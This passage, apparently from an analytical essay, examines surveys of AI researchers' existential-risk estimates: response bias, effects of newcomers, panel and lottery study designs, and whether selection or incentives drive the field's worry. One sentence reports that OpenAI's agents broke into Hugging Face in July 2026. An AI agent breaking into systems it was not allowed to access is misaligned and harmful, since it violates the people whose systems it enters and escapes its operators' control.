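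The doubled median overstates how much answers changed. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. People prefer round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when few answers change. The mean rose by only 2 points. The 51% isn't clearly an increase, because Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording.

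The authors' expected date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier over the four rounds, and 17 years of that shift came after 2022. Between 2023 and 2024, the expected date moved five years earlier, but their mean risk estimate changed much less. A safety organization that hired at random from this pool in late 2024 would have got people whose risk estimates averaged about 18%, not much higher than a year before.

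Asking researchers directly for a risk estimate also reveals little about what worries them. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% when asked and never consider a job in AI safety. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open-ended.

### Who answers

Nine in ten people who received the latest survey didn't reply, so the results could be off if worry affects who does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* found three researchers with complaints about the 2023 round:

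- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, because he thought that many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer".
- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, since the questions didn't say how extinction would come about.
- Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her for more work. She suspected that those who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

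Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that the field should have at least one survey that asks about existential risk. Her team had also invited more people from more conferences than before. She responded to the charge that the team's funding from effective altruists skews its work by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

Dietterich's refusal is the most useful of these cases, because a sceptic dropped out for the reason critics worry about. Other sceptics may have done the same without telling a journalist. The main reply, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so most people decided whether to take part before they saw a question about extinction. Few of those who started the survey skipped questions. But AI Impacts notes that its 2016 survey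 became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so some invitees probably recognised the sender and guessed that the new survey would ask about extinction.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that leading medical journals won't usually publish surveys with response rates below 60%. She suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried paying $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

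The size of the possible error is easy to work out. Suppose that people who give at least 10% are *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The odds among respondents are then *r* times the odds in the pool:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = r\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If 40% of respondents give at least 10%, and people who hold that view are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is about 18%. The person who made this argument rounded it to 20% and thought that even a threefold difference was implausibly large. The biggest difference in response rates that AI Impacts had found between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, was a factor of about 1.5. With a bias of that size, the true share would be about 31% if worried people reply more, or 50% if they reply less.

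Even if the true share were 18%, nearly one in five AI researchers would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so response bias is unlikely to explain away the worry. It could more easily explain the trend. If worried people were no more likely than others to reply in 2023 but 1.5 times as likely in 2024, the share giving at least a 10% chance would rise from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their estimate. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between those rounds, which leaves room for such a shift.

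AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws from. Safety teams at those companies recruit from this group.

### Did newcomers lower the average?

Newcomers alone could have lowered the field's average risk estimate. Suppose that all 400 people from 2022 stayed and their estimates average 35%, while the 700 entrants average 16%, like the machine-learning authors of 2023. The field's average would now be about 23%. If the entrants were as worried as the people already there, it would still be 35%.

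Newcomers could lower the field's average estimate by 12 points while barely widening the spread. If the standard deviation within each group were 24 points, as it was at the 2026 summit, it would be about 26 for the combined field, and a survey of 59 people couldn't detect that increase.

Some people who arrived after 2022 were already worried about AI risk. Pause AI and ControlAI, two campaign groups founded in 2023, have about 30 staff between them in the 2025 count, and few people with a p(doom) of 2% take such jobs. Some newcomers first encounter the subject through a public argument for high risk, and they tend to be worried before they hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average risk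 estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The machine-learning authors' mean on a similar question was 16.2%. The Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised its estimates. The talk added only about 6 of the 41 points between the two groups, so most of the gap existed before it began. The talk had its largest effect on the 15 people who had heard little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

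Newcomers probably lowered the field's average risk estimate, because far more of the new jobs were in government, companies and universities, which don't require much worry about AI risk, than in campaign groups. They probably also added people at both ends of the range. Both claims are inferred from how newcomers joined, and no survey has tested them. The summit's survey of the field's leaders shows no sign that their average fell or that their opinions spread out, but no earlier survey is similar enough to rule out either change.

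### The incidents of 2026

All the surveys above, including the AI Impacts survey whose results were published in September, collected their answers before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Any effect of newcomers on these figures is therefore separate from the effect of the summer's incidents, which have been pushing estimates up since.

The last large survey of experts before the break-in ran from 19 May to 10 June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That threshold is much lower than the one for p(doom), but if the institute surveys the same people again, the change in their answers will be a fair measure of how the summer's events affected their views.

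Only one poll of researchers since July has turned up, and it is small. Between 1 and 9 October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian). It asked whether an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Cybernews has no earlier round to compare these answers with, so they can't show whether concern has risen.

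Most of the other evidence consists of public statements by individuals. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had published 12 by early autumn. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

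Nobody appears to have surveyed safety workers since July. The incidents will have affected the next survey's results in several ways. They gave existing members a reason to raise their estimates, and they drew in alarmed outsiders such as the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. They may also have brought in calmer people, if companies responded by moving engineers into safety work. A survey of a new sample couldn't show whose minds had changed, but it could record when respondents joined the field. No published results from earlier surveys compare the estimates of people who joined before 2023 with those of people who joined later.

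## Panel and cohort studies that separate selection from changed minds

Researchers can compare cohorts, which are groups of people who joined the AI safety field in the same period, such as those who joined before 2023 and those who joined later. They can also run a repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample each time, or a panel, which surveys the same people again.

### What each design can show

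A repeated cross-section shows how the field's average risk estimate moved, but not whether anyone changed their mind. A panel tracks changes in individuals' estimates, but it misses everyone who joined the field after it began unless researchers keep adding newcomers. It also doesn't identify whether evidence, colleagues or the rewards of holding a view caused those changes. A cohort comparison shows whether recent entrants differ from veterans today, but it doesn't explain any difference.

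Repeated surveys and panels have given different answers about how much machine-learning researchers' views changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys from 2016 and 2019 that asked these researchers when AI would reach human level. The date by which they saw even odds of this moved from 2058 to 2060 overall, but from 2062 to 2076 among the people who answered both surveys. That panel was small enough for chance to explain the shift, and people willing to answer twice may be unusual. Even so, the stable overall figure is poor evidence that individual researchers' views were stable.

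### Time in the field, calendar year and year of entry

Someone who joined the field in 2021 and answers a survey in 2026 has been in it for five years. Her risk estimate could reflect those five years, the events of 2026, or the kind of person who joined in 2021. Researchers can't fully separate these influences, because time in the field always equals the survey year minus the joining year.

Let *a* be the change in a person's estimate for each year in the field, *b* the change for each calendar year, and *c* the difference between one year's entrants and the previous year's. If *T* is the year of the survey and *C* the year of entry, time in the field is *T* − *C*, and the estimate (apart from a constant) is

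$$a(T-C) + bT + cC = (a+b)\,T + (c-a)\,C$$

A survey can measure *a* + *b* and *c* − *a*, but not *a*, *b* and *c* separately. If everyone's estimate rises by 2 points a year and, at any given date, each cohort is 1 point below the one before it, at least three explanations fit the results exactly.

| Account | Each year in the field | Each calendar year | Each later cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events alarm everyone, and newcomers are calmer | 0 | +2 | −1 |
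| Events and colleagues both raise estimates | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Colleagues raise estimates, and newcomers are more worried | +2 | 0 | +1 |

A panel with no attrition would leave the same ambiguity. Surveying people on their first day would too, because newcomers' estimates could rise either because of that year's news or because different people are joining.

Researchers have to add an assumption to choose between the accounts, and the most useful one is that people outside the field react to events as people inside it do. Under that assumption, if the estimates of machine-learning researchers who never joined rose by 1 point a year, *b* would be 1 and the middle account would be right. The assumption could fail because safety researchers follow AI news more closely.

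The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If every cohort's estimate jumped by 10 points in autumn 2026, time in the field would be an unlikely cause, because it grows by the same amount every year.

### When panel members stop answering

People who stop replying cause difficulty for a panel study, but people who leave the field do not if they keep answering. Answers from a researcher who has moved to a bank, for example, are especially valuable.

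In a hypothetical panel of 100 people, half start with a risk estimate of 10% and half with 40%, so the average is 25%. A year later, 20 people from the less worried half reply, with an average of 8%, and 40 from the more worried half reply, with an average of 38%. The average of all 60 replies is 28%, so the panel seems to have become more worried, although respondents from both halves lowered their estimates on average.

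The most direct remedy is to find the missing panel members. Following up with all 40 may cost too much, so researchers can pick 10 at random and try to reach them with phone calls, payment and a one-question form. If the 10 average 5%, the best estimate for the whole panel is 60% of 28% plus 40% of 5%, or 18.8%. This assumes that nearly all 10 eventually answer and that the follow-up doesn't affect what they say. Each of the 10 represents four people, so one unusual answer can change the estimate a lot.

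If nobody can reach the missing people, researchers can give more weight to the replies of people who resemble them. This method, inverse-probability weighting, takes three steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of replying from what the panel already knows. Here it is 20 in 50 (0.4) for the less worried half and 40 in 50 (0.8) for the more worried half.
2. Weight each reply by one divided by that chance, which gives 2.5 and 1.25. The 20 less worried repliers now stand for 50 people, and so do the 40 more worried ones.
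3. Take the weighted average, which is halfway between 8% and 38%, or 23%.

After weighting, the panel seems to have become slightly less worried, which is closer to the truth than 28%. But weighting assumes that, within each half, people who didn't reply resemble those who did. If all 40 missing people had fallen to 5%, the true average would be 18.8% and weighting would have corrected only about half of the error. Weighting also fails if nobody in some group replies, and gives erratic results if very few do.

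The economist James Heckman proposed a model in 1979 for cases where people's reasons for not replying are related to the answer they would have given. It treats the decision to reply as the result of known traits plus an unmeasured inclination, and lets that inclination be correlated with the risk estimate. If the estimates (in log-odds) and the inclination follow bell curves together, the average among people who reply is

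$$m + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where *m* is the average that a full set of replies would give, *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimates and *ρ* is the correlation. The term *λ* depends on the chance of replying. It is about 0.11 for people who had a 95% chance and about 0.80 for people who had a 50% chance, since someone who was unlikely to reply but did so probably had an unusually strong inclination. Researchers first estimate each person's chance of replying and calculate *λ* from it. They then include *λ* when they model the replies, which yields an estimate of *ρσ* to subtract.

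If 60% of a panel replies, *λ* is about 0.64. If *σ* is 1.5 and *ρ* is 0.5, the replies are too high by 0.48 in log-odds, so a typical answer of 30% should be corrected to about 21%.

The model needs a variable that affects whether people reply but not what they believe, such as a randomly assigned payment. Suppose researchers offer $50 to half of the panel, of whom 50% reply with an average risk estimate of 30%, and $200 to the other half, of whom 80% reply with an average of 26%. The extra repliers must average about 19%, so reluctant people worry less, and the model extends that pattern to the 20% who still didn't reply. Payment may not work on AI researchers, though, as AI Impacts found that $100 didn't raise its response rate. Randomly varying the number of reminders might work better. Without any such variable, the correction rests almost entirely on the assumed bell curves, which nobody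 can check for people who never answered. Researchers usually do better to spend money on finding missing members than on modelling them.

Someone who changes her mind after one survey and leaves before the next is harder to correct for, because the panel, like the accounting identity, still records her old estimate. If that was 40%, an analyst testing whether doubters leave first would count her as a worried leaver, and weighting would compensate for her absence by giving more weight to people who said 40% and stayed. Asking one question every month, and again when someone resigns, would catch most such cases.

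### Fellowship cut-offs and lotteries

A panel of new fellows would show whether their risk estimates rise after they join, but not whether the estimates would have risen anyway. Researchers would also need to survey similar people who didn't join to find that out.

A fellowship that scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff provides a comparison group. If the cutoff is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 differ mostly by luck, so a gap between the two groups' p(doom) estimates a year later is probably due to the fellowship. This assumes that nobody can steer a score to just above the cutoff and that nothing else changes at the cutoff. The result applies only to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants might react differently.

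Selectors rarely admit applicants strictly by score. If scoring above the cutoff raises the chance of admission from 20% to 70%, and p(doom) a year later is 2 points higher just above the cutoff than just below it, the fellowship's effect is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4 points. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows from the applicants who reach them, so the final stage has no single cutoff to use.

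A lottery gives a cleaner comparison, because organizers draw names from applicants they would be equally happy to take. They then compare all winners, including those who decline, with all losers. Some losers will enter the field another way. If 80% of winners and 40% of losers join the field, and winners' average p(doom) is 2 percentage points higher, this implies that joining raised estimates by 5 points (2 divided by the 0.4 difference in joining rates) among people who would join only if they won.

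Both designs need survey answers from rejected applicants, who may not want to respond to the organization that turned them down, so an independent group should run the survey. Applicants may also exaggerate their worry on an application form, and an independent survey gives them less reason to.

### The sample needed to detect a five-point shift

The estimates at the 2026 summit of the field's leaders had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a difference *δ* between two separate samples with standard deviation *σ*, each sample needs

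$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, which comes to about 360 for a five-point shift. That is a third of the field's estimated 1,100 members, twice. Comparing the 44 replies to Bensinger's 2021 survey with the 59 from the summit could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points, even if the questions had been identical.

Having earlier answers from the same people greatly reduces the number of respondents needed, because most of the spread in answers comes from lasting differences between people. The requirements below assume a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers at two dates, which is a guess.

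| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 360 in each |
| Lottery, with everyone's estimate before the draw | 130 winners and 130 losers |
| Panel without a comparison group | 73 |

The panel's sample of 73 people is misleadingly small if the aim is to measure the effect of joining, because all of them could have changed their beliefs in response to the news. The panel would need about 180 people if the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.8. A study using an admission cut-off needs roughly three times as many people as one using a lottery. The lottery figure is for detecting a five-point effect of winning a place. If 40% of losers join the field anyway, as in the example, detecting a five-point effect of joining would take more than 800 people in each group.

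### The Harvard audience

The survey that Kestin and Soares ran at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 matched each person's answers from before and after the talk. About 180 people attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the analysis covers the 89 who did both. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band (midpoints 50% and 70%), but the average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

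Since these are the same people on the same evening, new arrivals can't explain the increase. Attrition could explain part of it, because 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and some may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 had changed their answers, the average rise among all 129 would have been about 4.4 points. If their answers had fallen by 14 points on average, there would have been no rise. There was also no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people may feel some pressure to agree with an argument they have just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous poll.

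The answers from before the talk are more informative about selection. People who had heard a lot about the subject arrived with about the same estimates as people who had heard little. If learning about the subject had made the audience worried, those who had heard more should have been more worried. The event, titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seems to have attracted worried people regardless of how much they had heard. However, this was a public audience, and only ten of the 89 called themselves experts.

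### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The largest panel of AI experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Its first three waves included 339 experts (119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts.

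The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. Selection at the start was stronger, since FRI's lists held about 4,000 names. Of those who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. That was twice the share among the people invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list on these and other traits, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in those traits had little effect, but reweighting can't correct for a difference in outlook between two economists of the same age, one of whom ignored the invitation.

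In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from its first wave for the first time. The question was how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Changes in who answered can't explain either rise, because FRI compared the same people.

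Of the 264, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. A repeated cross-section would have hidden most of that movement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that LEAP's repeated questions may help distinguish "genuine updating from noise". Two answers nine months apart can't do that on their own, since someone who picks a slightly different number each time would look as if she had changed her mind.

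In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Their median was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The question is close to p(doom), but its threshold is far short of extinction, and a permanent AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count.

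A p(doom) panel should also ask for the risk under different speeds of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If the same people answer again, researchers could tell whether any increase came from expecting faster progress or from thinking that progress at a given speed is more dangerous.

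LEAP may already include enough people for a first panel study of the field. If 28% of its experts have ties to effective altruism or AI safety, it has perhaps 90 such people, slightly more than the 73 that a panel needs to detect a five-point change. But some of them work on things other than AI safety, and FRI would have to ask them about extinction or disempowerment at least twice.

### A study of people joining and leaving the field

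Neither the Harvard survey nor LEAP set out to follow people into the AI safety field and out of it again. A study that did could start with fellowship applicants, of whom MATS alone had 2,203 in the summer of 2026, and add a random sample of current safety staff and a comparison group of machine-learning researchers. It would have these features:

- An independent survey team asks everyone for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment before 2100. People type any number, and employers and fellowships never see it.
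- Applicants answer before they learn whether they got in, then after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. A random tenth of them answer twice within two weeks, to measure noise.
- Anyone who changes jobs gets the same question within a month, and people who leave the field stay in the study.
- The team randomly varies how many reminders people get, and pursues a random quarter of those who still don't reply.
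- Fellowships allocate some of their places by lottery.

The lottery is the hardest part to get anyone to accept, but a fellowship may lose little by running one. MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants they would take that summer, and MATS made 126 offers. It could have given 71 places to the mentors' favourites and drawn the other 55 by lot from the remaining 118, so that every winner was someone a mentor wanted. Three such rounds would produce 165 winners and 189 losers. If a fifth of each group stopped replying, about 132 winners and 151 losers would remain, just enough to detect a five-point effect of winning a place.

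At $25 an answer, 2,000 people answering six times would cost $300,000. LEAP would owe its 339 experts $678,000 a year if they all completed every survey.

Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than money. In a field of about 1,100 people, an employer and a year of entry can identify someone, and researchers might not give honest estimates if they think colleagues could find out. The team should publish results only for large groups and store names separately from answers.

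## Telling selection apart from incentive-driven belief

If a panel found that researchers' risk estimates rose by 10 points during their first two years at safety organizations, they may have learned more about AI, or their careers may have come to depend on the risk being high. Critics of the field often confuse the second explanation with selection, but the two claims need different evidence.

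### A test question

Selection makes a group's average estimate unusual through who belongs to the group, and each member would give the same estimate anywhere else. Incentive-driven belief occurs when an individual's estimate is higher or lower than the evidence warrants because holding it brings money, status or belonging. One test is whether the person would hold the same estimate if their job, pay and friends did not depend on it.

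People can pass the test and still be mistaken, or fail it and be right by luck. The test also concerns what people believe rather than what they say, so it doesn't cover a researcher who deceives a funder, but not herself, by saying the risk is 30% when she privately thinks it is 5%.

Suppose a student reads about AI for a year, puts the risk from it at 30% and then applies for a safety job. She would still say 30% if every employer turned her down, so her arrival raises the field's average by selection alone. The cause is less clear if she formed her view in a university group where all her friends were worried, because she would have been rewarded for worrying before she had a job.

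A researcher whose risk estimate goes from 10% to 25% after an organization hires her is a harder case. She may say she has read forty papers since then. The test is whether the same papers would have moved her as far if she had read them while working at a bank. Her colleagues complicate the answer because they tell her arguments she hadn't heard, which is social influence and may also be good evidence, and are friendlier to people who agree with them, which is an incentive. She probably can't separate the two effects by introspection, since reasoning towards a convenient conclusion feels much like any other reasoning.

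Suppose an employer hires only people who put p(doom) at 20% or more. Of 100 applicants, 60 are at 5% and 40 are at 30%, so the applicants average 15% and the staff average 30%. Once applicants learn of the threshold, 20 of the 60 at 5% might persuade themselves that 20% is right. The employer then hires 60 people, who average 26.7%. The incentive has raised the applicants' average to 18% but lowered the staff's, because people who raise their estimates to meet a threshold tend to stop just above it. A very high average at one organization is therefore weak evidence that its staff changed their beliefs to get hired.

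### Money that changes nobody's mind

Funders can shape a field's average even if everyone in it passes the test. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened in medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had first suggested that suppressing them might prevent heart attacks, warned that the drugs could be dangerous. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and makes the drugs look good.

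Drug companies funded research that used the quicker method. Researchers who used it published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the American regulator's advisory panels, and their measure became standard even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

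Morganroth had held the same views before the companies approached him. Winkle changed his views after he found signs that the drugs had deadly side effects. He began testing them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Neither man changed his beliefs to suit a funder, and the companies only decided whose work would grow.

To answer the objection that money must have influenced the researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers who followed the rules of probability and ignored who paid them. The researchers chose between two treatments that worked 50% and 45% of the time, but their methods differed, so the worse treatment looked better to some of them. When one left, a newcomer copied the method of somebody already there, most often somebody productive. A company then paid for extra trials by anyone whose method overstated the worse treatment by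 more than 3 percentage points. Even modest payments made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, though they had no effect if all the researchers started with the same method. An independent funder could make matters worse by rewarding the most productive researchers, since company money had helped to make them productive.

The AI safety field meets the model's main condition, because estimates of the risk vary widely. Suppose 100 people could do safety work, and half put the risk at 5% while the other half put it at 30%. A worried funder who supports 40 people from the second half and 10 from the first creates a field whose average estimate is 25%. A funder who thinks the alarm is overdone and does the reverse creates a field that averages 10%. Everyone in both fields is sincere, so urging them to be more candid would not change either average. A second funder with different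 views might help, unless it ranks applicants by publications that the first funder's money made possible.

A large difference from the drug case is that no decisive trial exists for p(doom). Several of the company-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that proved the drugs dangerous, and sincere people can correct themselves that way when a decisive test exists.

### What each explanation predicts

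Selection, incentives, social influence and evidence can each make a field worried about AI risk, but they imply different patterns in people's risk estimates as those people join, stay in and leave the field.

| | Before joining | After joining | After leaving | Private and public answers | Across employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already unlike the pool's | No change | No change | The same | Differ from the first day |
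| Incentives | Like the pool's until a job is in sight | Move towards what the job rewards | Move back | Differ if people are only saying it, the same if they believe it | Follow what each employer rewards |
| Social influence | Like the pool's | Move towards colleagues' estimates | Fade slowly or stay | Differ a little | Follow colleagues, even where pay is equal |
| Evidence | Like those of equally informed outsiders | Move with the news, as informed outsiders' do | No change | The same | Similar wherever people know the same facts |

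A reversal in someone's risk beliefs after they leave a safety job is the clearest sign that incentives shaped those beliefs, but it's easy to misread. Garriga-Alonso became less worried before he left his safety job, so losing the salary can't explain his lower estimate. An estimate might also gradually fall after someone leaves because they no longer hear their colleagues' arguments every day.

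Some evidence concerns people's risk estimates before they join the field. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk was already very worried before he began, and Kestin and Soares think self-selection is one likely reason. Few of those people can have been paid to work on AI risk, though some may have come with worried friends.

The best data on differences between employers come from the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia. The median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome from human-level AI was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both. If working for a company generally led people to play down the danger, industry's figures for bad outcomes should have been lower. This rules out a large effect across the whole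 industry. However, it is weak evidence about the leading AI companies, whose staff were a small part of the sample, and medians that cluster on round numbers can hide modest differences.

In the same survey, people who had thought a lot about the question put the probability of extinction at 9%, and people who had thought little about it put it at 5%. Those who had thought more also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, against 10%). A reward for sounding the alarm wouldn't explain that second difference. People who expect AI to matter enormously may think about it more, or thinking about it may lead them to expect extreme outcomes.

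### The argument about Tetlock's forecasters

In 2023, users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this under a post on the low risk estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped organize. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

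One commenter attributed the gap to AI safety workers standing to gain money and status from inflating the danger, and to people who overestimate the risk being more likely to enter the field. Another accepted the point about entry but thought selection could also lower forecasters' estimates, since those who put the risk above 1% might already have left forecasting for safety work. He also thought safety research was a poor way to get rich. The first side answered that a safety researcher's job security and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. A third commenter disliked this line of reasoning because it is easy to reverse, since AI developers profit if people think the risk is low, and because the same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change.

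The loss of worried forecasters to safety work can't explain much of the gap. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 10% and the other 80 put it at 0.5%. If half of the worried ones moved into safety, the average would fall from 2.4% to about 1.6%, but the median would still be 0.5%, and the tournament's headline figures are medians. Some excellent forecasters with higher estimates have also stayed, such as the group Samotsvety, which has a strong record and gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

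The claim about safety workers has a problem too. One participant in the thread said the tournament's experts were mostly not safety workers, though he later became less sure. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are better evidence of selection. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, versus 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stuck with such an odd project were unusually open to odd conclusions.

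People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. People in AI safety aren't paid to worry about nuclear war, so this pattern counts against pay alone as the explanation. It fits a general tendency to see the world as dangerous, which people would bring with them into the field. It also fits the influence of a community that talks about all three risks, so it doesn't rule out a desire to belong as a motive.

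The tournament's shorter-term questions have since provided another check. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, whereas the experts should have overestimated it if they had been exaggerating what AI would do. Experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

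This makes it unlikely that the experts had inflated their forecasts of AI progress. They could still be wrong about danger, because someone can forecast benchmarks well and exaggerate what follows from them. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views about long-term risk.

The reply about getting rich deserves more credit than it got, but it only addresses why people join the field. An engineer who could earn more elsewhere hasn't joined a safety non-profit for the money. Six years later, though, her reputation and most of her friendships may depend on the field, and she may have no equally interesting alternative. Incentives are therefore a weak explanation of why people became worried, but a better one of why some of them might be slow to stop. Another commenter replied that safety staff have skills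 employers want, which addresses salaries but not friendships or status.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Some people give up money to act on their risk estimates, and Jacob Coxon is the clearest recent case. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

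The remark answers a common charge. Ghaffary writes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed the industry's warnings as a way to market its products or to win regulation that favours the leading companies. Coxon's exit rules out the simplest form of this charge, that he talked up the danger to raise the value of his Anthropic shares. He also worked on pretraining, so his job never depended on AI being dangerous. One forum user compared citing alignment researchers on AI risk to citing theologians on the existence of God, and said it would mean more if someone who had worked on making AI capable came to agree with them, which is close to Coxon's case.

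Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. They had less to lose, so their exits are weaker evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI, like Coxon's, is stronger evidence, because he risked nearly $2 million by leaving.

Coxon's resignation doesn't rule out that he stood to gain from his warning. He still held OpenAI equity when he resigned, although it is hard to say whether the warning would raise or lower its value. He also gained an enormous audience and the support of people he respected, though he had little reason to count on either. The description of what he gave up also comes from him.

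However much money someone gives up by leaving, their exit shows only what they themselves believe. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but the shares he lost are not evidence of what those people believe.

### Staff whose shares reward optimism

Employees who stay at AI companies usually own shares, which would presumably fall if governments halted development, and this should push their risk estimates down. Yet Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate of more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ghaffary reports that in the same week Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

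Christiano's remark comes close to being a statement against interest, because he was criticizing an organization he had just agreed to help govern. Hubinger's incentives are more mixed. A high risk is bad for his shares but makes his alignment work more important, so no one can say in advance which way his incentives point. A critic could therefore use incentives to explain anything he says. To make that explanation testable, the critic would first have to predict a direction, for example that employees with the most shares will worry least.

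Samuel Marks's remark that the more senior people at Anthropic are more concerned bears on that prediction, since senior staff presumably own the most shares. If he is right, owning shares doesn't lower concern enough to make the biggest holders the calmest. It could still lower concern somewhat if the earliest recruits started out so worried that even their reduced estimates of the risk are higher than everyone else's.

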